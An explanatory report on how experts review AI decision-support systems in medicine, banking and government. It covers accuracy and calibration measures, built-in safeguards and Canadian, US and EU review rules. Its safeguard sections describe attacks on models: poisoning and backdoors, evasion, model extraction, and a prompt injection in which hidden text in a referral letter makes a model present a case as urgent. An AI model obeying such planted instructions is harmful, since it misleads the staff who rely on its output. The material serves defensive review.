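# Expert review of AI decision-support systems for robustness, security and safety

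## Decision-support systems, expert review and the measures a reviewer uses

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, forecast or recommendation to use in making a decision. A probation officer may consult a reoffending score before advising a court, and a nurse may get an automated warning that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The person can overrule the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration, similarly treats software as supporting a clinician if it informs or influences a decision and its makers do not intend it to replace or direct the clinician's judgement.

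In an expert review, qualified people who did not build the AI decision-support system assess it and its method, then report their judgement with reasons. Errors can arise in several places, so reviewers first need to know how the system produces its output.

### From data to decision

ADNEX, a model for women with an ovarian tumour, is a convenient example because *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports the model's results in full. Its developers fitted it to the records of 5,909 patients whom hospitals recruited between 1999 and 2012. A doctor enters a new patient's details, and the model returns a probability that the tumour is malignant. To turn that probability into a recommendation, somebody has to set a threshold, often 10%. The advice is advanced surgery if the probability is at or above the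 threshold, and a conservative operation if it is below. The surgeon and the patient then decide.

The data can be wrong before any modelling starts. In *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, the researchers deliberately left in a variable recording where the pain was. One of its values was "no pain", which revealed the outcome, and the model scored a perfect 1.000. Without that variable, the same data support a score of about 0.96. The model can also fail through overfitting, which means that it has learned the random noise in its development data. Its predictions for new people then tend to be too high for those at high risk and too low for those at low risk.

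A threshold can itself be wrong, because it reflects a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is. Choosing a 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises a statistical index, because the usual index treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad.

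The person using the system can also introduce errors through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. The FDA distinguishes two forms of this bias: following wrong advice, and failing to act because no advice came. Urgency makes both worse, so the agency doubts that a clinician making a time-critical decision can check the basis of a recommendation.

### Robustness, security and safety

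Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working acceptably when its inputs, population or conditions change. Security is protection against deliberate interference, unauthorised access and theft. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from using the system, including when its output is wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also treats the three separately in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework it is now revising. NIST's definition of safety covers only "defined conditions", so a reviewer has to ask who defined them and whether they match the ward or courtroom where the system is used.

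Imagined cases show how the qualities come apart:

- A sepsis score keeps its accuracy across ten hospitals, but any employee can edit the stored inputs, and alarms reach the ward too late to help. It is robust, and neither secure nor safe.
- A tumour model sits on a server that no intruder can enter. Its developers used patients from a university hospital, and at a regional hospital it overstates the risk, so surgeons operate on people who did not need it. It is secure, and neither robust nor safe.
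- A clinic uses an erratic model, with settings that any visitor could change, to choose the order of its reminder calls. Staff ring everybody the same day. It is safe, and neither robust nor secure.

The clinic's model is safe only because of how the clinic uses it. The same software could do harm if staff had time for only half the calls.

Robustness usually fails because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. The standard test is external validation, which means testing a finished model on people, places or periods that its developers did not use to build it. A model of coronary artery disease described in *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) shows why reasoning is no substitute for this test. Its developers used 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres, of whom 31% had the disease. The model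 overestimated risk among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, although 44% of them had the disease and the higher share might have suggested that it would underestimate.

Security concerns malfunctions that an adversary provokes, which *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020) distinguishes from those that arise naturally while a program runs. In data poisoning, for instance, an attacker adds false records to the development data to degrade the model or plant a hidden weakness. External validation on ordinary patients could easily miss that weakness, because those patients would not trigger it.

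### Who reviews, what and when

Writers disagree on who counts as external. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor external if the organisation hires them from outside, and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others it does not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) limits external oversight to people with no employment or contractual ties to the organisation, which excludes hired consultants. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) has a "second party" category that includes another team at the same company. The labels are therefore a poor guide, and it is more useful to know who paid the reviewers, what they could inspect and whether the owner could withhold the report.

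*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company knows its system but has a conflict of interest, while outsiders often lack the access to judge the risk. Cen and Alur would give every auditor at least black-box access, meaning that the auditor can submit inputs and observe outputs without seeing the inner workings. They concede that this access reveals nothing about what the developers intended or whether the developers followed good practice.

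A review can have any of four objects:

- **The modelling method.** Reviewers ask whether the data, the assumptions and the type of model suit the decision.
- **The code.** *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how Malta's technology regulator requires a code review to confirm that a program does what its owner's blueprint claims. A program can pass and still carry out a bad method faithfully.
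- **The running system.** Here the inputs, the screens, the users and the results all count. *Auditing of AI* (2024) uses the term "impact audit" for a study of the effects of a system's outputs.
- **The organisation.** *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that audits of governance give broader and more durable coverage than audits of a model, though the latter give the most direct view of dangerous capabilities.

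Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a finding about one part of a system as a finding about the whole. Even a good review of the code does not show what happens when the system is used on a hospital ward.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends starting a review before the system is used, early enough to fix what the reviewers find but late enough that they can assess the actual system. It suggests allowing one to three months. Reviews during use are too rare. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a study of a tool in use at a New York hospital group, notes that only a few studies have measured how models perform after deployment. Reviews also take place after an incident, when investigators work backwards from the harm.

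No review stays valid indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. They are writing about the most advanced general-purpose models, large AI models that can do many tasks and that their makers change constantly. A review of a fixed scoring formula should stay valid longer, although the population being scored still changes.

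### How a review differs from tests, audits and safeguards

Developers rightly test their own systems. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, contains questions for them to answer, such as whether they have tried to break into the system and whether users might rely on it too much. But the people answering may want the system to launch, and they may all hold the same mistaken assumption, which an outside reviewer is there to question.

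An audit, in the strict sense, compares a system with fixed norms. The Australian Government's *Terms and definitions* describes an AI audit as an evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an external audit to end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. Expert reviewers can decline to give such an outcome, and they can also report that a system meets every requirement but that the requirements are wrong for this use. A certificate formally states that a system has met set requirements, so its value depends on those requirements and on how well the system was checked against them. In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Brundage and colleagues, for example, use "audit" both for verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true, and for open-ended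 evaluation of a company's systems and practices, which overlaps heavily with expert review.

A built-in safeguard is a technical measure inside the model or its data processing that prevents, detects or limits a fault while the system runs. It acts on each case, whereas an expert review judges whether the whole system, including its safeguards, fits its purpose. Suppose a hospital's software rejects any heart rate above 300 as a typing error. A reviewer would ask whether the patient then goes without a score and whether anybody notices. The reviewer might also point out that the rule misses dangerous errors, such as an 80 entered for a patient whose heart rate is 180. Reviews can miss faults too. Under the Canadian guide, reviewers are to make sure that effective security safeguards are in place, but they may assess the documents without reproducing the system's outputs, so they may not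 discover that a well-documented safeguard fails in use.

### The measures

Suppose a system screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 100 of them have. The counts are invented.

| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that get an alert, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that get no alert, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are for true cases, here 80 of 170, or 47%. A nurse who answers an alert will therefore find a sick patient slightly less than half the time, even though specificity is 90%.

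Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the disease is. At a clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have the disease, the same system, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, would raise 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 7%. A vendor's accurate figure from one hospital can therefore be misleading at another.

Van Calster and colleagues report a validation of the ADNEX model on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of those 434 women and 164 women with benign tumours, which gives a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 64% and a positive predictive value of 72%.

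All of these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC (called AUC in some sources) does not, because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks people. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy patients score 0.5 and 0.1, there are four ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

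Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients given a 10% risk, about one in ten should turn out to have the disease. The crudest check divides the number of cases that occurred by the number predicted, which is the sum of the model's probabilities. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are right on average. For the ADNEX model the ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more malignant tumours than predicted, even though its AUROC was 0.91.

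A model with a good AUROC can still give badly wrong probabilities. In an example suggested by Van Calster and colleagues, if every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the ranking of patients would not change and the AUROC would stay at 0.91. But no woman's estimated risk could exceed 1%, so no patient, including those with cancer, would reach the 10% threshold for recommending advanced surgery.

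Real models with similar AUROCs can also differ in calibration. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation on two million British patients, cited by Van Calster and colleagues in their 2019 paper, QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and Framingham 0.776. Anyone choosing by AUROC would take Framingham, but it overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20% predicted risk, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. Reviewers often have to work out calibration themselves because developers leave it out. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that calibration is the measure most often missing from machine-learning studies across medicine, including studies that claim external validation.

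Even a model that does well on both counts may add little to a decision. One way to check is net benefit, which subtracts false alarms from true positives after weighting the false alarms by their cost:

net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) ÷ number of patients

At a threshold t the weight w is t ÷ (1 − t), so at 10% each needless operation counts one ninth as much as a cancer found. ADNEX scores 0.44. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery without using a model would score 0.43 on the same counts. The difference is equivalent to finding between one and two extra cancers per 100 women. It is small partly because the threshold is low and half the women had cancer, so operating on everyone was already a fairly good policy.

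## Safeguards built into models and data processing, and what they leave for a reviewer

Every built-in safeguard depends on an assumption about the data, the attackers or the staff, and cannot check that assumption itself. For example, a rule that rejects heart rates above 300 works only if the number it receives is a heart rate. Much of a reviewer's work on safeguards is finding and testing these assumptions.

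Some safeguards deal with accidents and others with attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, gives the standard vocabulary for attacks. Three classes apply to predictive models, the kind behind most scores and forecasts. Poisoning means putting false records in the training data or tampering with the model during development. Evasion means altering an input to the finished model to change its answer. Privacy attacks involve querying the model to learn about the people in its training data or to copy the model itself (model extraction). Generative models, which produce text or images, also face prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model instructions that conflict with its owner's, either directly or through a document that the model reads.

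NIST published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agents, systems that use a model to take actions as well as give advice.

The 2025 taxonomy leaves out unintended failures and ordinary computer break-ins, so a reviewer who worked only from its list would not look for mistakes such as a wrong unit of measurement.

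### Checking values and records as they arrive

The first safeguard is usually a set of range and type checks on each record. The software confirms that a date is a date and a number is a number, and rejects or flags numbers outside a lower and an upper limit. This catches typing errors, empty fields and broken sensors, but not wrong values that have the right type and fall within the limits.

Suppose a hospital system advises on treatment from blood results and takes glucose in mg/dL, but one laboratory reports it in mmol/L. One mmol/L of glucose is about 18 mg/dL, so a patient at 12 mmol/L has about 216 mg/dL, which is high. The software drops the unit and treats the value as 12 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The value passes the range check, which accepts anything from 2 to 600, perhaps because somebody widened it to suit both units. The system then recommends glucose for a patient whose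 glucose is already high.

Raising the lower limit to 40 would stop this error, but it would also reject a genuine reading of 30 from a patient who needs help within minutes. It is better to attach a unit to every value and convert the value before the check. A reviewer can test this by sending known values from each laboratory through the whole chain and comparing what the model receives with the original report. The reviewer can also plot the stored readings by laboratory. If one laboratory's readings mostly lie between 4 and 15 and another's between 70 and 270, they are almost certainly using different units.

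A detector of unusual inputs measures how far the whole record lies from the data used to build the model, and warns the user or withholds the score if the distance is large. This helps against distribution shift and some manipulated inputs. For example, it should flag a glucose reading of 12 mg/dL from a patient who is awake and whose last reading was 210.

The detector works only if the development data were clean and bad records differ visibly from good ones. If the unit error was already in the development data, the detector will not flag a reading of 12. If a clerk enters 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, the weight is high but plausible, so the detector may miss it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result for detection when normal and abnormal data overlap. They also report that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly, so a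 detector is not an easy substitute for a robust model. To test a detector, a reviewer can give it records from groups that the developers left out and deliberately corrupted copies of ordinary records, then count how many of these it catches and how many ordinary patients' records it stops by mistake.

Developers apply the same idea before training by removing outlying records that an attacker may have planted. One early method tests each record and drops it if including it makes the model less accurate. Whether this works depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to ruin the model usually has to spoil a lot of data, and the damage shows up in the overall accuracy figures. Getting the model to misjudge one kind of patient takes fewer records and may leave those figures almost unchanged. The same is true of a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers an answer of the attacker's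 choice. Without some assumption about the attack, developers can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data.

It is therefore more useful for a reviewer to check who can write to the training data, and whether anyone can trace each record to its source, than to search for poisoned records. Access control often deserves the most suspicion, and reviewers have found it inadequate in Dutch government algorithms and a US Army command system.

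Systems that keep learning from their own inputs need particular care. The taxonomy describes three poisoning incidents, against a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, and in all three the owners were updating the model continuously. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British nuclear regulator, says the owner of such a system would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe. Adelard thinks this is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

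### Withstanding manipulated inputs

Evasion happens outside laboratories too. In the second half of 2020, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks that several US state agencies relied on. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of other people.

The most direct defence is adversarial training. During training, developers repeatedly alter examples in ways that make the model err, label them with the correct answers and train the model on them. The model becomes more resistant to similar changes, but it usually becomes less accurate on ordinary cases, and its results may become less fair across groups. A reviewer should ask for each group's accuracy on ordinary cases, with and without adversarial training.

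Adversarial training relies on real attackers making changes like the ones the developers made. Researchers tend to look for the smallest mathematical change that works, but real attackers may be cruder. US prosecutors say that one man used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me. For a loan score, a reviewer could begin by listing the fields that an applicant controls. An applicant can restate an occupation but cannot easily alter ten years of repayments, so a test that freely changes both simulates a very unlikely attack.

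Certified methods avoid this guesswork. They prove that no change below a stated size, of whatever kind, can alter the model's answer. In randomised smoothing, the software makes many copies of a record and adds random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. It runs all the copies through the model and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the record moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of them still get the same answer. If there are two possible answers, and the winning one comes up with probability p, the answer cannot change until the record has moved by at least

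R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.90 that point is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius R is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

A reviewer should check where p came from, because the software can only estimate it. If 90 of 100 noisy copies agree, the true probability could well be lower than 0.90. A cautious estimate, at 95% confidence, is about 0.84, which shrinks the radius from 0.32 to 0.24. Adding more noise can also shrink the radius. If doubling σ to 0.50 makes the model so unsure that p falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the radius falls from 0.32 to 0.26. Some records get no useful certificate, and the reviewer should find out whether they belong disproportionately to one group of patients.

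The radius is in the model's own units, so its practical meaning depends on how the developers scaled the inputs. If they divided glucose by a standard deviation of 60 mg/dL, a radius of 0.32 covers a change of about 19 mg/dL, provided nothing else in the record changes. The unit error moved the reading from 216 to 12, more than ten times as far. Worse, the software may correctly certify that the answer for the false record would remain "dangerously low" at any reading up to 31, when the patient's real value is 216.

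If the developers built the model on adults and the hospital uses it on children, a child's result may be stable and still wrong. Stability also does not correct a badly chosen target. Suppose the developers wanted to predict who needs intensive care but trained the model on who received it, in a hospital that was short of beds. The smoothed model would reproduce the effects of that shortage and still attach certificates to its predictions, because the formula contains only σ and p, and neither measures whether a prediction is correct.

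Formal verification also gives a guarantee, but by logical proof instead of sampling. It takes a lot of computation and scales poorly, so it has mostly been limited to smaller networks, and the tools support only some mathematical operations. A reviewer needs to check exactly which property the developers proved and whether anyone on the ward depends on it.

### Protecting the training data and the model

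In a study of a rare disease, learning that someone's record is in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Querying the model to find this out is an attack called membership inference. Other privacy attacks reconstruct parts of the records.

Differential privacy limits both. The usual method restricts how far any one record can influence the model during training and adds random noise, so that training would be nearly as likely to produce the same model without that record. A number called ε sets the limit. In the basic version, including or leaving out one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a patient is in the data can become at most 52% sure when ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure when ε is 1.

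The value of ε matters far more than the label "differentially private". The 2020 US census release used ε = 19.61, at which the same calculation puts the ceiling at practically 100%. At that value, the theorem alone guarantees almost nothing, although the actual leakage may be much smaller than the ceiling allows. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring the leakage. To do this, an auditor plants artificial records in the training data and tests whether the model's outputs reveal them.

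A reviewer should also check what counts as one record. If each admission is a separate record, a patient admitted five times has an effective ε five times as large. At a nominal ε of 1, this raises the ceiling from 73% to over 99%.

Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and it does not stop anyone from copying the model. In an extraction attack, the attacker sends queries and uses the answers to build a model that behaves much like the original. The attacker can then study the copy at leisure, which makes evasion easier to plan. Owners limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones, but determined attackers can get around both measures. Recent evasion methods that rely only on queries typically need fewer than 1,000. A daily limit of 10,000 per account is therefore little protection, and a reviewer should also ask how many accounts one person can open.

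### Filtering what comes out

An output filter checks the result before the user sees it. In a numerical system, it may be a simple rule that blocks any dose above a maximum. In a generative system, it may be a second model that checks for forbidden content. In both cases, someone has to specify in advance what counts as a bad output, and Adelard notes that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour. For example, a filter with a maximum of 10 units will pass a dose of 8 for a patient who should have none. Reviewers can test for this with outputs that are harmful only in context.

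Prompt injection exposes the same weakness. A language model might, for example, summarise referral letters so that a nurse can rank them. Generative models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so a letter could contain hidden instructions to describe the case as urgent. The filter would then receive a fluent summary of an urgent case, with nothing forbidden in it.

No current measure fully protects against this. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume an injection can succeed and limit the damage, for example by giving different models different permissions. A reviewer can therefore suppose that an attacker already controls the model and list which records it could open, what it could send out and which actions it could take without a person's approval. A false summary does less harm if the nurse compares it with the letter than if the system automatically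 uses it to book the appointment.

### Handing the case to a person

A system with a confidence threshold gives no advice when the model's confidence is too low and sends the case to a fallback, usually a member of staff. This catches hard cases and some unfamiliar ones. It works only if the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, so a reviewer should check the model's calibration on recent data from the deployment site.

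Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that passes pages it is unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, the study's researchers found 100 that had been manipulated, mostly by simple means such as cropping, masking or blurring. The fallback gave the analysts a chance to catch those 100. But the sample contained only uncertain cases, so it cannot show how many manipulated pages the detector accepted with confidence. Some attacks aim to produce a wrong answer with the highest possible confidence.

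The staff also need enough time. If a system handles 2,000 cases a day and is unsure about 15% of them, 300 go to the fallback. If the staff can check only 100, the other 200 wait, or somebody quietly lowers the threshold so that fewer cases are referred. A reviewer should check the queue as well as the model.

Doctors need to see how confident a decision-support system is to weigh its advice, but an attacker can use the same number to see whether each small change to an input is helping the attack. Hiding the number slows the attacker down, but some attacks need only the final answer, so a hospital would give up useful information for limited protection.

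Logging lets people discover a fault later and trace its cause, but it doesn't prevent the fault at the moment of decision. After a poisoning attack, it may also help investigators find the records responsible. The log has to hold the input as it arrived, the model version, the output and what the person did. If it stores only a converted glucose value, for example, nobody will be able to tell that the laboratory sent a different unit. A reviewer can test the log by trying to reproduce the score of a case from six months ago. Somebody also has to read the log, and its owner has to protect it, since it may contain as much personal data as the training set.

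Human override is the last safeguard, and designers often rely on it to make up for weaknesses in all the others. Adelard warns that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who can diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. To do this, they need time, information that does not come from the model, and the authority to disagree. An override button is not evidence that they have any of these. A reviewer can insert wrong recommendations into a simulation and count how many the staff reject. Researchers have also studied how people respond to real advice in Copenhagen's emergency call centre.

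### How defences fare when outsiders test them

Developers' own tests of their defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues recount that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and that Florian Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented 13 other defences. These cases show that a good result in the original paper is weak evidence that a defence works, though they don't give a failure rate, because the testers chose their targets. Authors often try only well-known attacks, whereas a serious outsider designs an attack for that particular defence. Testing this way is slow and difficult, and many authors do it less rigorously than they should.

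Both of those studies date from 2020 or earlier, but language models were no better protected in 2025. Developers had proposed more and more defences, yet Vassilev and colleagues still judged current models "highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection. They name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as exceptions that have remained effective, but these are defences for predictive models, and they reduce accuracy or require more computing.

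*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) extends to AI the logic Kurt Gödel used to show that no fixed set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. According to NIST's summary, the paper proves that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every prompt from an attacker who adapts. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that a hospital's system will be secure next year, and NIST wants continuous monitoring and updating to replace a "one and done" approach. The proof does not establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, and a good filter may still deter most people.

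Defences are also hard to compare. Hamon and colleagues called for standard methods of assessing robustness in 2020, but five years later, according to the NIST taxonomy, unreliable benchmarks still made published results impossible to compare. For now, a reviewer learns more by asking who tested a defence, whether the testers knew how it worked, and how much it reduced accuracy.

### Why a system still needs safeguards

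Safeguards act on every case while there is still time to prevent harm. A hospital that processes 2,000 blood results a day will process about 180,000 during a three-month review. If one in 1,000 contains a typing error, a range check can stop many of those 180 errors before anybody uses the results, while the reviewers' report will come too late to stop any of them. The check also works equally well at any hour.

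Imperfect protection against attackers is also useful, because most attackers will make only a limited effort, and a defence that an expert can break in a month may be enough to deter them. But a safeguard covers only the part of the system where its designers put it. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before looking for hazards in the AI component, which requires people who can assess more than the software.

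| | Built-in safeguard | Expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | During training, or within moments of each case | Over weeks or months, before use, at intervals or after an incident |
| Scope | One field, record, output or training step | The method, data, software, staff and purpose, as far as access allows |
| Who judges | The software, by rules its developers set in advance; staff, when it refers a case to them | Qualified people who did not build the system |
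| What it can detect | Faults and attacks that its designers anticipated, such as an impossible value or a low-confidence score | Wrong assumptions, such as a mistaken unit, an unsuitable population or a badly chosen target |
| How it fails | Passes a wrong value that looks normal, stops a genuine one, or gives way to an attacker who adapts | Misses what reviewers cannot inspect or do not think to test, arrives too late, or goes out of date |

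## What reviewers are told to check: rules in Canada, US banking and the European Union

Canada, three US banking agencies and the European Union have each set out what to check before an organisation relies on a decision-support system. Canada's rules bind federal departments, the US guidance is for banks, and the EU's AI Act applies to companies and public bodies that supply or use AI. They differ most in who does the checking. A Canadian department has to consult a qualified expert, a US bank can use its own staff, and most makers of high-risk systems in the EU may assess their own products.

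| | Canada | US banking | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Mandatory for federal departments | Guidance, not enforceable in itself | Law; duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 |
| Systems | Administrative decision systems at impact level 2 or above | Complex quantitative models, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets | High-risk uses and products named in the Act |
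| Reviewer | One expert, or at least two at level 4 | Objective experts inside or outside the bank | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body |
| Publication | The review or a plain-language summary | None | An entry in a database, with exceptions for policing and migration |
| After a bad finding | The department responds, and a senior official considers both documents before launch | The bank adjusts, restricts or rebuilds the model | The provider must correct the system; authorities can withdraw it and impose fines |

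### Which systems the rules cover

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any tool or statistical model, even a simple scoring formula, that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a benefit. The department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, algorithm, data, impact and type of decision. The total score places the project at a level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact), and peer review is compulsory from level 2.

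Because the department scores its own project, the reviewer's first job is to check the answers. Under the Government of Canada's January 2025 guide, a reviewer who finds discrepancies that call for a new assessment must stop until the department has dealt with them. But a project that the department wrongly puts at level 1 never reaches a reviewer. The scoring rules make this error easier to make, because a department that reports enough mitigation measures has its impact score reduced by 15%. This can move a project from just above the level 2 threshold down to level 1, where no outside expert has to check whether the measures work.

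On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued the US guidance to replace guidance from 2011. Bankers know the new text by its Federal Reserve number, SR 26-2, and the old one as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

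That leaves out some software with large effects. Suppose a bank's program rejects every applicant who missed two payments in the past year, because a manager thought that sensible. The manager didn't use a theory to choose the rule, so the program is probably not a model, even if it rejects thousands of people. A Canadian department that used the same rule to refuse a benefit would have to complete an impact assessment.

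For models within the definition, the amount of checking depends on materiality, which combines the model's purpose with the bank's exposure to it. A model that prices a $20 billion mortgage portfolio needs rigorous validation. For a model that forecasts branch visits, it may be enough to list it and monitor whether the bank starts using it for something important.

The AI Act classes two groups of systems as high-risk. The first covers products, including many medical devices, that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law. The second covers listed uses in areas such as education, employment, policing, migration and essential services, including credit scoring, reoffending scores and the ranking of emergency calls. A provider, meaning the company or body that develops the system or has it developed, can decide that a listed system poses no significant risk because, for example,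 it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. A reviewer working in 2026 can use the Act's requirements as a checklist, but cannot yet fault a provider for breaking them.

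### The gap for generative and agentic AI in US banks

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI, except for generative and agentic AI, which a footnote excludes as "novel and rapidly evolving". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the exclusion more fully in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose, and that new technology may need a different approach. She expects banks' other risk-management practices to cover generative and agentic AI in a way that encourages innovation.

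Some practitioners agree that the old guidance did not fit. A contributor to the community blog of FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, argues that the guidance was written for systems whose soundness could be expressed in a few equations. A generative system's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the documents it searches, the tools it can use and updates the vendor may make without notice.

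Critics accept much of this but object that the agencies put nothing in its place. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, points to chains of agents in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and an error can spread through a whole process with nobody clearly responsible for it.

The speed of change is not a very convincing reason for the exclusion. It would justify avoiding a detailed rulebook, which would soon be out of date, but SR 26-2 prescribes almost nothing. Its main advice is to use competent and independent reviewers, compare outputs with results, and keep monitoring. None of that depends on a particular technology, and a system that changes every week needs monitoring more than a stable one. Other regulators have not made the same exclusion. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026),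 the British principles on model risk apply to every model that informs a business decision, including AI, and Canada's banking regulator will explicitly cover AI and machine learning from May 2027.

Banks still have to manage the excluded systems, a point Stanley (2026) makes to bankers in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. The footnote leaves the choice of controls to each bank's own risk management, but banks have no agreed account of what controls would be adequate.

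In April, the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to bank executives. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to 2 December, contains no such request. The closest item is a proposal on third-party risk, which the agency put out for comment in September.

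On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to the systems SR 26-2 leaves out. It uses the term "super intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that examiners consider the possible consequences of a failure, how much the system can do on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may thus be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is a better test than the definition in SR 26-2, under which a simple rule may not count as a model.

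The OCC's framework is for examiners. It creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, also published questions, document lists and risk tiers for state examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). That month, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies on agentic AI, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

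### Who may review

A Canadian department must consult at least one expert for a system at level 2 or 3 and at least two at level 4. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant work experience, although the department may accept a mix of education and experience. They must also be able to get the necessary security clearance. They can come from a government body, a university, a civil society group or a private company. A federal advisory board can also do the review.

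The Government of Canada wants both technical and ethical expertise. The guide strongly recommends several experts at every level, but a level 3 project can meet the minimum with one. That person may have to judge the system's statistics, security, privacy measures and fairness.

Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, which include earlier work on the system, a professional or personal tie to the department, and payment for the review. If the department can't resolve a conflict, it should not hire the reviewer. The guide also warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems, because each would have a reason to be lenient. A department may still pay its reviewers if it documents the payment and treats outside reviewers fairly.

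US supervisors describe the reviewer's role as effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. All three are necessary. The person who built a loan model has the expertise but not the independence. A junior analyst in another department may have both, but lacks the standing if the head of lending can ignore the analyst's report.

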